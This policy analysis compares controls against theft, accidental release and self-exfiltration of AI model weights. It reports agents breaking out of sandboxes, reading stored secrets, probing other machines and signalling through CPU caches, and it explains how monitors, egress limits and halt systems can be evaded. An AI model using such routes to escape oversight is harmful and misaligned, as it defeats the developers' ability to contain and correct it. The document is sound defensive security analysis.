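"Strong" means a competent version of the control would block or catch most attempts or mistakes of that kind. "Partial" means it covers only some routes or only slows things down, and "none" means it has little or no effect. The theft column assumes the thief is a criminal group or an insider. Against a leading state, its "strong" ratings would fall to "partial" at best. All the ratings are judgements, because developers publish very little about how their controls perform under attack.

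| Control | Theft | Accidental release | Self-exfiltration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access management | Strong | Partial | Strong |
| Approval by two people | Strong | Partial | Partial |
| Staff vetting | Partial | None | None |
| Encryption and confidential computing | Strong | Partial | Partial |
| Registry of copies | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Release checks | None | Strong | None |
| Egress limits | Partial | None | Strong |
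| Sandboxes | Partial | None | Partial |
| Monitoring of agents' actions | Partial | Partial | Strong |
| Power to halt a job | Partial | None | Partial |

Only release checks protect strongly against accidental release. Most of the other controls block people and programs that lack permission, but someone who exposes weights by mistake usually has permission to handle them.

### Controls on people with access

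Access management determines which people and programs can read the weights. To stop insider theft, RAND recommended keeping the list of authorised staff short and also having them work with the weights only through software that performs a few approved operations, so that nobody can open the file and copy it. This software needs careful design, because someone could copy the whole model by repeatedly calling a function that returns a single weight.

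RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to a model's weights. Some insisted that the weights could not be secure unless that number fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical. A well-designed interface makes the disagreement less important because it lets many people use the model without being able to copy the weights.

Access management works equally well against a model if it covers agents' accounts. An agent that runs under an employee's login can reach whatever the employee can reach. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026), more than 20 experts ranked areas of work, and detailed permissions for agents came third in importance. The July incident shows why they matter, because OpenAI's agents read hundreds of stored secrets, and a rule about who may enter a system is little use once an agent has found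 someone's credentials for it.

Requiring a second person's approval prevents anyone from accessing the weights alone. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a version in which an employee who needs access must use a physical security key, give a reason and get that approval at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. A dishonest employee would need an accomplice, and a hacker could not access the weights with just one stolen account.

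Two-person approval is weaker against a model because inference servers have to load weights automatically, so an agent that took over such a server might never need a human's approval. A hacker could do the same, but an insider usually could not, which is why the theft rating stays at "strong". A persuasive model might also talk both people into agreeing. Against accidental release, the second person helps only by checking where the weights are going. The researchers who published WizardLM-2 were entitled to handle the model, and a colleague who confirmed only that would have let the release go ahead.

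Staff vetting means checking backgrounds before hiring and watching afterwards for warning signs, such as an undeclared second job like Linwei Ding's. RAND recommends starting an insider-threat programme at SL3 and adding occasional tests of employees' integrity at SL4. Vetting has no effect on outside hackers. It also does little to prevent mistakes, which honest people make too, or to stop a model from tricking a loyal employee into carrying its weights out.

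### Anthropic's measures of May 2025

Two-person approval was one of more than 100 new security controls that Anthropic announced when it released Claude Opus 4. The company had not established that the model needed this level of protection and adopted it as a precaution. According to the announcement, the controls were aimed primarily at sophisticated non-state attackers.

The full report specifies that these attackers were criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, "basic insiders" and state-sponsored groups carrying out broad, untargeted attacks. It excluded sophisticated insiders, insiders working for a state, and states that set out to get the weights. Anthropic was therefore offering protection against a disgruntled engineer, but not against one recruited by a foreign intelligence service.

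The model itself appears on neither list. Anthropic considered six routes: employees' devices, suppliers, physical break-ins, cloud systems, the expansion of limited access, and the final removal of data. The only mistakes mentioned are badly configured cloud systems that an attacker could exploit. Policymakers should not cite these measures as evidence that Anthropic had dealt with accidental release or self-exfiltration, although some of them help with both.

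The value of a control can depend on the threat. Anthropic tightened the review of changes to important code and, to keep work moving, used Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files. Claude can help catch malicious code that a thief tries to slip in, but if Claude itself is misaligned, it may let harmful changes through. Limiting Claude to routine changes reduces the potential damage, but an assessor should check whether that limit still holds as staff delegate more of their work.

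The number of controls is a poor guide to how well they work. Anthropic reported that outside auditors had suggested important improvements to the initial design. Its plans for further work began with reducing exceptions to its controls and ways around them, so some staff or systems were evidently exempt in May 2025. Anthropic also took a useful step to protect copies held elsewhere by requiring partners that host its models to have equivalent protections, including approval before anyone deploys a model.

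### Protecting and tracking the copies

Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the right key can read it. Someone who steals an encrypted disk without the key cannot use the weights on it. Ordinary encryption protects the weights in storage and in transit, but the chips need the decrypted numbers to run the model. An intruder who has taken over an inference server may therefore be able to read them from its memory.

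Confidential computing is meant to close this gap by decrypting data only within a heavily protected part of the machine, as SecurityWeek explains. The processor sets aside an area of memory that even the machine's administrator cannot read. The developer's key server sends the decryption key only after the processor supplies signed proof that the approved program is running in that area. The processor then decrypts the weights there, and only the model's answers come out. An intruder who controls the rest of the machine sees encrypted data. Copying the encrypted weights to another machine doesn't help, because that machine cannot supply the proof needed to get the key.

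RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step, but in mid-2024 the technology was not yet ready for everyday use with leading models. Two years later, the experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked implementing it as the fourth most important priority, so much of the work presumably remains. When a developer says it encrypts its weights, an assessor should find out whether the weights stay encrypted while the model is running, and whether research copies are protected in the same way as the copies that serve customers.

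An agent on another machine would face the same obstacle as a hacker. The rating for self-exfiltration is only "partial" because the protection depends on the approved program being sound. If the developer's agents help write or review that program, a misaligned model could leave a flaw in it. Encryption also makes a file left in a public folder harmless, unless the key is there too. It doesn't help when an employee decrypts the weights for a customer trial and then puts them in the wrong place.

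A registry of copies records where each copy is, who is responsible for it and when they should delete it. The registry does not stop anyone by itself, but RAND described centralizing copies on a few monitored systems as a prerequisite for many other controls. At SL2, researchers may make their own copies if the developer regularly searches for those copies and protects them properly. At SL3, researchers cannot make extra copies.

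A good registry reduces the number of badly guarded copies a thief could find and forgotten copies staff could publish by mistake. In an emergency, the developer can also use it to identify what to shut down. A complete registry could have prevented OpenAI's six-day delay in shutting down its overlooked checkpoint. But a registry lists only the copies somebody has entered, so the developer has to compare it with regular scans of its own network. Neither the registry nor the scans will reveal a copy on a thief's computer.

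Release checks compare what is about to become public with what someone has approved. They work well against accidents because most releases go through a few known routes, where software can check every file. A thief or a misaligned model can usually choose a route without a check.

The checks have to cover changes in settings as well as uploads. RAND cites a 2023 breach in which Microsoft AI researchers accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data. Several leading models would fit in that space, so the size of the weights does not protect them from this kind of mistake. RAND recommended working out in advance which configuration errors would endanger the weights, and training the employees who could make those errors.

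### Egress limits

An egress limit caps how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. It turns the size of the weights into a defence, because the time a copy takes is

time = size ÷ rate.

A one-terabyte file takes about 28 hours to send at 10 megabytes a second, and about 116 days at 100 kilobytes a second. If the sender first compresses the file to a quarter of its size, the 116 days fall to 29. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found that compression weakens limits on upload speed as a defence.

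The limit gives the developer time to notice the transfer but doesn't prevent it. If the developer has a 2 per cent chance of detecting the transfer on each day, independently of the other days, the chance that it remains undetected for *T* days is 0.98 to the power *T*.

| Data to send | Limit | Time needed | Chance of finishing undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 terabyte | 10 megabytes a second | 28 hours | 98% |
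| 1 terabyte | 100 kilobytes a second | 116 days | 10% |
| 250 gigabytes, after compression | 100 kilobytes a second | 29 days | 56% |

The 2 per cent daily chance of detection is invented, but the comparison shows how much the limit's effectiveness depends on monitoring. To bring the chance of escaping detection back down from 56 to 10 per cent, the developer could lower the limit to 25 kilobytes a second or raise the daily chance of detection to about 8 per cent.

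The lowest workable limit depends on what the computers do. A token of English text takes up about four bytes, so 100 kilobytes a second is enough for roughly 25,000 tokens a second, or 500 users who each receive 50. A server that produces video or a research cluster that exchanges checkpoints with another data centre needs far more. This may partly explain why RAND's experts argued so heatedly about such limits. Some thought the limits were extremely useful and had almost no side effects, while others thought they were ineffective and very damaging to legitimate work.

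The developer also has to add up its limits. A hundred groups of servers, each capped at 100 kilobytes a second, can together send 10 megabytes a second, which brings the time to copy out a terabyte back to 28 hours. An intruder with administrator access may be able to raise a limit that exists only in software, so RAND called for hardware to enforce it at SL4.

By 2025 Anthropic had limited how fast data could leave its internal systems, but it called the limits preliminary and did not disclose the rate. It expected the limits to eventually be low enough to make it very difficult to get the weights out undetected, even for an attacker who had otherwise broken deep into its systems. Setting the limits had already helped in another way, because Anthropic had to learn how data was leaving those systems.

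A limit on a network connection slows a human thief and a model equally, so the developer doesn't have to guess anyone's intentions. In the table, the limit has a higher rating against self-exfiltration because a model has to use the network unless it can get a person to help. A thief with access to the building can instead copy the model to a portable drive and carry it out. At 500 megabytes a second, copying a one-terabyte model takes about 33 minutes. Guards, locked server rooms and encryption protect against this kind of theft.

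The limit also doesn't catch a mistaken publication through an approved channel. A developer that sends models to a cloud partner, or publishes some of its models openly, has to allow very large files through at least one channel. An employee who picks the wrong model for that channel will send it at full speed, and the transfer will match the pattern the monitoring system treats as normal.

Small files get through too. The 731-megabyte file from the July incident would take about two hours to send at 100 kilobytes a second, and a password would take no noticeable time. An agent's harness is also small enough to send out quickly.

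Some harm involves no outgoing data. An agent with enough access could take down one of a company's internal services with a few commands that never leave the company's network. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) says the company would have refused to give Claude that much access a year earlier, but by May 2026 such access was routine and had made its developers more productive.

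### Sandboxes, monitoring and the power to halt

OpenAI's recent measures mainly aim to control agents. Its sandboxes failed in July, and they failed again on a smaller scale on 20 September. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI自曝模型突破网络限制，最强AI停训11天并升级安全防护* (2026), a research model in training got limited internet access through a misconfigured DNS resolver, a service that looks up the numerical addresses of websites. This time OpenAI's monitors detected the problem. The company paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and fixed it.

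OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes the protections that followed. OpenAI now trains its most capable models without live internet access, and it blocks the connection in the network and cloud systems as well as in each sandbox. The sandboxes restrict the files and tools a model can use, and virtual machines, which are simulated computers, keep jobs separate. To look for gaps, OpenAI also has its strongest models try to reach the internet, break out of their sandboxes or contact other isolated agents.

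EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that OpenAI did not claim these barriers were unbreakable, and that it concluded from what happened in July that sandboxes alone could not contain highly capable models. Sandboxes are rated "partial" against self-exfiltration because of two escapes in three months. They also offer some protection against theft, because an outsider who uses hidden instructions to take over an agent can reach only what the sandbox contains.

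OpenAI's ban on live internet access covers research, including training. Once a model has passed a safety review, employees can use it with access to both the internet and company systems. An agent working for an employee is likely to be closer to valuable systems than one in training, and OpenAI relies more on access rules and monitoring to control it.

#### Monitoring

OpenAI monitors all activity by its frontier research models and all internal uses of models with tools. Other models read the agents' reasoning and actions, and can raise an alarm or pause the job. Developers have this advantage against a misaligned model but not against a human thief, whose thoughts they cannot read. In July OpenAI had not been monitoring its agents' reasoning, and the agents were active for eleven days before an alert led to an investigation.

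The evidence for the newer monitoring is encouraging but thin. The monitoring worked in one real incident, the September escape. OpenAI also reran a small set of internal cases in which a model had misbehaved, and the new system caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before. OpenAI rated everything the system missed as low in severity. In one of the missed cases, the model could not find a resource it had been using and connected to other machines without a good reason. It also tried and failed to get into other employees' machines. Little harm came of it, but an agent looking for its own weights might begin in a similar way. Rerunning known cases also can't show how the system would handle a model that misbehaved in a new way.

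Monitoring AI agents can also help with theft and accidental release when an agent is involved. It might catch an agent following an outsider's instructions to steal weights, or one about to back up weights to a public folder. It will not detect a person who steals or releases weights without using an agent.

#### Halting a job

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system, also called Control Room, that can stop a job. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains how it works. When the monitoring system flags a job to be stopped, it sends the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and, finding that it doesn't, refuses the request. This takes up to 35 seconds because the software stores recent permissions for a short time instead of checking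 them on every request. OpenAI is trying to make the stop immediate.

If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the jobs it covers. An agent therefore cannot keep itself running by disabling the system. In November, Control Room covered all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, and the company was extending it to other research. OpenAI has separate ways to take down the models that serve customers.

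A 35-second stop is quick compared with the time it takes to move weights. At 10 megabytes a second, 350 megabytes could leave in that time, about a three-thousandth of a one-terabyte model. But an agent could still send out a password or delete a database. The delay before anyone gives the order to stop usually matters more than the 35 seconds. In July, a 35-second stop would have been little use until somebody knew it was needed.

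Being able to halt a job is only a partial control, even with good monitoring. Refusing a request for model output stops the agent from deciding what to do next, but does not by itself end a program the agent has already started. If that program is copying a file, somebody also has to end it or cut the connection. Once a copy is running on someone else's computers, the developer's halt order has no effect on it.

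OpenAI has also argued, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, that no frontier reinforcement-learning run should continue without structured safety documentation to justify it. If developers adopted this rule, a run with missing safeguards would stop even if no monitor had raised an alarm. OpenAI calls its guidelines early and expects them to change.

### Choosing a combination

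Together, access management and release checks protect strongly against all three risks, so a developer with little time could sensibly start with them. It should then add other controls, because any single control can fail. RAND called for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

Layers of control are independent only if no single failure can remove several of them. If the same administrator account can approve access to the weights, raise the egress limit and switch off the monitoring, an intruder who gets that account can defeat all three controls. The same is true of an agent that gains administrator access, as OpenAI's did in July. A developer can check whether its layers are independent by listing which controls each powerful account can disable.

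An assessor can also match the controls to the steps a model would have to take to escape. Access management makes it harder for the model to reach its weights, and egress limits and monitoring make it harder to get them out unnoticed. If better limits and monitoring cut the chance of getting the weights out unnoticed from 10 to 2 per cent in the earlier example, the chance of self-exfiltration falls from one in a thousand to two in ten thousand. None of the ten controls directly reduces the 5 per cent chance that the model is inclined to try, which depends on how the developer trains it.

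A second layer is hardest to find for accidental release, where the table has only one "strong" rating, so the developer has to build that layer from partial controls. It could encrypt every stored copy, keep the keys on a separate system, and have a second person check the destination before anyone decrypts a copy to send it out. If an employee then made a folder public by mistake, the copies in it would be unreadable without the keys.

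## Where controls conflict

A control that protects a model from theft can also block people from checking it for misalignment, or hide the behaviour they are looking for. The table lists five such conflicts. Developers or regulators have acknowledged some of them, and the rest are inferences from how the controls work.

| Measure | Reduces | Makes harder | Stated or inferred? |
|---|---|---|---|
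| Fewer people near the weights | Theft, accidental release | Finding out whether a model is misaligned | Stated |
| Hardware that hides computation | Theft by insiders | Monitoring what a model does | Inferred |
| AI agents that run defences | Theft by hackers | Containing a misaligned model | Partly inferred |
| Secrecy about defences and incidents | Theft | Judging misalignment from outside | Stated |
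| Isolation from the internet | Theft and self-exfiltration over a network | Research and realistic testing | Cost stated, loss of realism inferred |

### Fewer people near the weights

Letting only a few people access a model protects against theft and, to a lesser degree, accidental release. But a model may behave better when it recognises a test, so researchers who want to know what it is inclined to do need to examine more than its answers, which may require giving more people access.

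The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* acknowledges the conflict. It is part of a voluntary code of practice that developers of the most advanced models can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. Appendix 3.4 gives evaluation teams whatever access their tests need. This can include a model's activations (the intermediate numbers it calculates while producing an answer), its gradients (which show how changing each weight would change a result) and the version with the fewest safeguards. The appendix also requires developers to consider the security risks of this access and take appropriate precautions, but it doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable. Appendix 3.5 extends the access to independent outside evaluators, except when the model is no riskier than an existing safe one or the developer has searched and found nobody qualified.

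Evaluators can do much of this work without holding the weights, but they need a lot of data. A model with 100 layers, each producing 10,000 two-byte numbers per token, would generate 2 megabytes of activations per token, about 500,000 times as much data as the text itself. Sending these activations to an evaluator's office would take 20 seconds per token under an egress limit of 100 kilobytes a second. A full set of gradients is roughly as large as the model, because it has one number for every weight. If a developer raised the limit to let this data out, a thief could also copy the weights out faster.

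The obvious compromise is for evaluators to run their analysis on the developer's machines and take away only the results. In plans published in October 2024 under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic described research tools that work without direct access to the weights. METR's investigators likewise worked at OpenAI after the July incident. Under the EU code, outside evaluators also need their own security protocols, and background checks if they might be able to read the weights.

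The designers of such tools can't anticipate every experiment, so a researcher with a new method may need more access than the tools allow. In *Security*, a talk on what it would take to reach SL5, Thiergart (2025) warned that the extreme compartmentalisation usual in US government programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much to be practical.

The code forbids developers to store or analyse the inputs and outputs of outside tests without the evaluators' permission. This protects the tests and the evaluators' independence, but it might also make it hard to notice a thief who has taken over an evaluator's account. The developer could presumably still measure how much data leaves without reading it, though the code does not discuss this.

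Outside access can improve security too. OpenAI says joint testing with American and British government evaluators found security problems in its products and led to fixes. That is good evidence for letting outsiders test products, but weaker evidence that giving them deep access to a model is safe.

Giving a few vetted evaluators deep access through a guarded interface is probably worth the added theft risk. Nearly all the uncertainty in the earlier estimate of self-exfiltration came from how inclined the model is to attempt it, and deep access is one of the few ways to reduce that uncertainty. The case for giving evaluators their own copies of the model is much weaker.

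### Hardware that hides computation

Confidential computing hides a model's calculations even from the administrators of the machine it runs on, which makes theft by an insider harder. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes monitoring that depends on seeing some of those calculations. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and refer anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and available reasoning. Detectors outside the protected memory would therefore be unable to inspect the model's internal activity, though OpenAI does not discuss this.

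The same hardware could also hide a stolen or escaped copy of a model. If a thief or the escaped model rented machines with confidential computing, the cloud company could not inspect their memory to find out what was running. It would still see the payments, network traffic and number of chips in use.

A developer can avoid most of the conflict on its own machines by running the detectors inside the protected area, as part of the approved program, and letting only alarms and encrypted transcripts out. But OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the inference computing it covers, so the developer would need that much more protected capacity. Every change to a detector would change the approved program, and somebody would have to review the new version before the key server accepted it. The review makes it harder for an insider to sabotage the monitor, but it delays improvements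 after a new kind of misbehaviour appears.

Investigating old incidents would still be difficult. Anthropic found its fourth test incident months after it happened. A developer that kept only the alarms could not make such a discovery, so it should also keep the transcripts and require two people's approval to decrypt them. Keeping the activations as well is impractical, since the activations for a billion tokens from the model in the example above would fill 2 petabytes. Investigators would have to recover the activations by running the old transcripts through the model again inside the protected hardware.

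### AI agents that run defences

In the same August post, OpenAI wrote that it expected models "to soon drive most security work, including defending against other models". Attackers can use agents too, as the Cathedral intrusion showed. A defending agent can check code and settings continuously and find a flaw before a thief does.

But to fix the flaw or expel an intruder, the agent needs permission to change code, cancel credentials and stop programs. A misaligned model could use the same permissions to weaken monitoring or reach its own weights. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked areas of work by cost-effectiveness and gave fifth place to studying how an AI system might attack the infrastructure it runs on.

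Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* reports that OpenAI advises organisations to introduce defensive agents in stages, starting with read-only scans and alert reviews, then adding live alert sorting and a few automated actions. OpenAI also advises keeping humans in charge of high-impact decisions. This is sensible for AI developers too, but read-only access still carries risks. An agent could read stored secrets, as OpenAI's did in July, and a list of unrepaired flaws would help a model plan an escape. A read-only agent should therefore have no access to passwords and keys, and it should not keep the lists of flaws it compiles.

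When a developer uses its models to test its own containment, as OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes, another difficulty is that a misaligned model could find a gap and not report it. The developer can check for this by planting flaws. If a model conceals one flaw in ten at random, the chance that it reports all of 20 planted flaws is 0.9 to the power 20, or about 12 per cent. With 30 planted flaws, the chance is about 4 per cent. But this works only if the model cannot tell the planted flaws from the real ones, and models are getting better at recognising tests.

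Repeating the search with a second model helps if the two do not share the same fault, so the second model should preferably come from another developer. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often sided with the agents whose transcripts it was reading, which is a reason not to rely on a single model's judgement of related models.

Nobody has a good answer to the problem of speed. A person who must approve a thousand actions a day will either delay the defence or stop reading the requests. One partial solution, again an inference, is to let agents act without approval when their actions only reduce access, such as pausing a job or cutting an outside connection. A misaligned agent could use these actions to cause an outage, but not to send weights anywhere. Agents would have to be barred from using them on the monitoring system.

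### Secrecy about defences and incidents

A thief who knows how a developer's defences work can plan around them, but an outsider judging the risk from a misaligned model needs some of the same details. Anthropic said it kept the published description of its 2024 plans general after weighing transparency against the need to protect sensitive security details. METR's reviewers thought less of Anthropic's monitoring after seeing examples that the public risk report left out, so someone who had read only the public version would have been too confident in the monitoring.

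The case for secrecy is stronger for some facts than for others. A network plan or a list of exceptions to the rules is useful to a thief as long as it is accurate. An account of an incident is much less useful to a thief once the developer has repaired the flaws. OpenAI admits in its technical report on the July incident that, with hindsight, "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response." That admission is almost useless to a thief but valuable to anyone assessing how well OpenAI watches its agents.

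A developer can share facts that are still sensitive with a few people in confidence. Developers that follow the EU code report to the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees such models, and EU law protects the confidentiality of what they send. In Gekker and colleagues' study, experts ranked trusted systems for sharing incidents and threat intelligence second in importance among the areas they considered. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

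Confidential sharing still leaves the developer to decide what is sensitive, which can lead to disputes like a recent one at OpenAI. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the company dismissed three safety and alignment researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak, who had been the technical contact for METR's investigation, wrote that the company gave his communication with METR as the reason. Balesni wrote that he was told he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, and denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property. OpenAI said that all three had broken clear policies on sensitive information more than once, that the violations went beyond work with an outside evaluator, and that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns.

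ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes that OpenAI's public statement was no more specific than that. It also quotes the researchers' letter, which says Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Outsiders cannot tell from these accounts whether the company was protecting its secrets or discouraging criticism, because the evidence that would settle this is confidential.

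Even if OpenAI is entirely right, employees who are unsure what they may tell an evaluator will probably say less. A developer could reduce that uncertainty by writing down which kinds of material staff may share and having a second person check and record each transfer. The record would protect both the employee and the company, and the check would catch some accidental disclosures.

### Isolation from the internet

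Cutting a research cluster off from the internet removes a route that a hacker could use to get in or an agent could use to get out. It also stops employees from accidentally publishing files directly from the cluster, but it slows research. After the July incident, OpenAI paused its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that could reach the internet, then reviewed the work case by case. By 18 August, many jobs involving its most capable models were still waiting, and the company wrote of "great cost and delays". It was moving safety and alignment work to the new environments first. Otherwise, the stronger security would have delayed the research most likely to reveal or correct misalignment.

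Isolation can also make tests less realistic. Appendix 3.2 of the EU code requires developers to test a model with the kind of tools it is likely to have in use, which for many models include a live internet connection. Kitson (2026) reports in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* that OpenAI's models now train on a stored copy of the web. This compromise lets them practise searching and reading without being able to contact anyone.

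A stored copy may not bring out the behaviour that matters most. An offline test might have missed the unauthorised actions that the UK AI Security Institute saw from Claude Mythos 5, although it would also have protected the outside world from them. A model trained in a substitute internet might also learn to treat real systems as practice targets, given that Anthropic's models attacked real companies partly because their prompts described everything as a simulation. This effect of training is speculation, but a developer could test for it by varying the clues that a system is real, as Anthropic did after its incidents.

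Complete isolation is difficult even for a research cluster. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI造了个“假互联网”，两个被隔离的AI竟靠CPU缓存暗中传话* (2026), OpenAI still needs some outside connections to collect performance data, store logs and check identities. In one OpenAI test, an agent that started with full control of a machine reached outside addresses through the permitted connection to a performance-data service. OpenAI says it has fixed the problems its tests found, but each remaining connection needs the same scrutiny.

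Isolation is harder still for models that serve customers. Thiergart listed as an open question whether a developer at SL5 could keep serving its models to users at all. Some people conclude that protecting against states would slow research too much to be worth attempting. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage calls this view reasonable but disagrees, arguing that weights specifically are a good target for protection. If so, a developer could apply the strictest isolation to the machines that hold the weights and looser controls elsewhere, which would slow research less than isolating everything equally.

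### Measures that help against all three

Keeping fewer copies of the weights largely avoids these conflicts. Any copy could be stolen by a thief, misplaced by an employee or reached by an agent, and deleting a checkpoint nobody uses doesn't affect evaluators. The EU code includes both a registry of every place where unreleased weights are stored and a limit on how many people can reach them without going through a hardened interface.

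Narrower privileges work in much the same way. Since July OpenAI has been reducing standing privileges, which are permissions that stay in force when nobody needs them. An expired permission is useless to a thief with a stolen account or an agent that finds an old password, and expiry also prevents some mistakes by staff. It can protect staff in other ways too. Wang, one of the three dismissed researchers, wrote that OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. By her account, she had once needed that access for work and could not get the IT department to remove it. Automatic expiry would have removed it without a request.

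Simpler systems also help. Thiergart argued that complexity gives attackers more to exploit, and that reaching SL5 would require radically simpler systems. With fewer services and settings, staff also have fewer chances to make a mistake and an agent has fewer routes to explore.

The American think tank CNAS (2026) notes that a model under an adversary's influence may behave much like a misaligned one, and that many of the same detection and mitigation tools apply to both. For example, an alarm for agents that start collecting credentials goes off regardless of who, if anyone, is directing the agent. But CNAS adds that misalignment can arise in training without any adversary and may get worse as models improve. Developers therefore can't rely on alarms based only on the habits of known attackers.

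Keeping fewer copies of the weights does little to protect research know-how, and deleting every copy can hinder an investigation. Anthropic had to rerun its models to find out that the models had been reckless, which would have been impossible if it had deleted them. A developer should therefore keep one well-guarded copy of any model involved in a serious incident until investigators have finished with it.

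## Reading company safety frameworks

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and what protections each one requires. A reader can find out which of the three risks a framework covers by making four checks:

1. Which attackers does the company name?
2. Which attackers does it exclude?
3. Where does the model itself appear as a possible actor?
4. What evidence would show that the protection works?

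Exclusions are easy to miss because a company may put them in a footnote. For the third check, it helps to search for "sabotage", "autonomy" and "misalignment" as well as "self-exfiltration". For the fourth, a list of controls shows only that the company has made an effort. It would be better to have results from trials in which hired attackers, or the model itself, tried to get the weights out.

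Anthropic's framework is a good place to start because the company keeps its old versions online. Anthropic has published nine versions since September 2023. The latest, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July, and the company still listed it as current on 2 December.

### What "containment" covered in 2023

In the first version, Anthropic separated deployment risks, which come from using a model, from containment risks, which come from merely possessing one. Its two examples of containment risk were a malicious actor stealing a model and using it to produce weapons of mass destruction, and a model that "autonomously escapes during internal use".

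When Anthropic rewrote the policy in October 2024, some readers complained that the new security standard covered only theft, while containment had also covered self-exfiltration. They were right about the definitions, but the protections in the 2023 policy covered less than its definition of containment did.

Anthropic ranked its protections by AI Safety Level, or ASL, a scale separate from RAND's SL1 to SL5. It placed its models of the time at ASL-2 and wrote detailed commitments for ASL-3, the next level. It thought an ASL-3 model was unlikely to get past even simple measures against stealing its own weights, so it aimed the containment measures for that level mainly at thieves. At ASL-3 Anthropic also promised to monitor its logs of internal use for unexpected attempts by AI systems to take real-world actions, which might have caught an escape. Only a sketch of ASL-4 included monitoring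 specifically for attempts to exfiltrate weights, with alarms that would trigger a shutdown. The rewrite therefore removed a definition and a plan, but no firm commitment aimed specifically at self-exfiltration.

Anthropic's 2024 rewrite of its policy did weaken one trigger for ASL-3 protections. Under the 2023 policy, a model needed those protections if it passed half of a set of tests for autonomous replication. One sample test asked the model to write a worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine. Each copy had to call Anthropic's own service for its decisions, so the test measured whether a harness could spread while the weights stayed where they were. From 2024, passing such tests led only to more testing and faster preparation of safeguards, because Anthropic had decided that the level of ability it first considered did not justify ASL-3.

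The 2023 policy also contains the closest thing to a commitment on accidental release. Anthropic promised to keep weights in a secure environment "to reduce the risk of unsanctioned release", which could include accidental release but could equally mean a deliberate leak by an employee.

### The exclusion of insiders

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of October 2024 is much more specific about attackers. Its ASL-3 standard was meant to protect against most attempts to steal weights, including those by criminal groups, corporate espionage teams and Anthropic's employees. It did not cover state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, or about ten non-state groups with state-level resources. In 2023 Anthropic had promised to make theft expensive even for states, so the new standard was weaker on that point, though easier to check.

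Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* listed employees among the attackers it was meant to protect against, but a footnote excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". In May 2025 Anthropic widened this exclusion, in what it called a minor revision. The revised policy (2025) promises protection against "basic" insiders, who have no access to the systems that process model weights, but excludes "sophisticated" insiders, who have such access or can request it. The main text still listed employees, although the footnote now excluded those best placed to steal the weights. A disgruntled engineer with routine access to those systems would count as "sophisticated", even if they were unskilled and did not work for a foreign state.

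Anthropic gave a reason for each of the two dangers that called for ASL-3 security. The first danger was that a model might help people with basic training make weapons. Anthropic argued that this depends on many people getting an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a general trick for getting round a model's safeguards) than through theft. Few employees could steal the weights, so they added little to the risk. The second danger was that a model might automate AI research. Anthropic's main worry in that case was sabotage by the model inside the company, which does not require theft.

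The first argument is reasonable about probability, since fewer potential thieves means a lower chance of theft, but it is weaker about harm. A single employee could post the weights online, where anyone could get a copy without safeguards. The company could not recall those copies, whereas it can often fix a jailbreak. The second argument correctly separates theft from misalignment, but the danger of sabotage doesn't make theft by an employee less harmful.

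The 2025 policy addressed risks from the model's own actions separately from the security standard. Once a model could fully do the job of an entry-level remote researcher, Anthropic would have to explain how it had reduced the risks from misaligned goals to an acceptable level. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that threshold, but admitted that the threshold was becoming hard to rule out with confidence. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway.

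Anthropic planned independent checks of its risk assessment, audits of a sample of controls, and attacks by well-known outside testers. These are the right kinds of evidence, but the findings were to go to Anthropic's management, and the public would see only summaries. The policy also expected 5 to 10 per cent of employees to work on security, a figure that is easy to publish but doesn't show whether an attempted theft would fail.

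### Do a cloud provider's staff count as insiders?

In late 2025 a critic argued in an online forum that Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy, in which it promised protection against corporate espionage teams. Amazon and Google were running Claude in their data centres, and Microsoft was about to. If a senior executive at one of these companies ordered a theft, the company's team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines, and the critic believed a competent team could then extract the weights. The critic estimated a 6 per cent or so chance that any of the three would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year, but mainly objected that Anthropic's practice did not match its written commitment.

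Two people from Anthropic replied. One, a senior security official, wrote that ASL-3 protections applied in cloud environments as they did everywhere else. The other argued that the May 2025 change had put this scenario out of scope, because people at a partner company can be insiders too. This argument relied on a common security definition of an insider as anyone with authorised access, whoever employs them.

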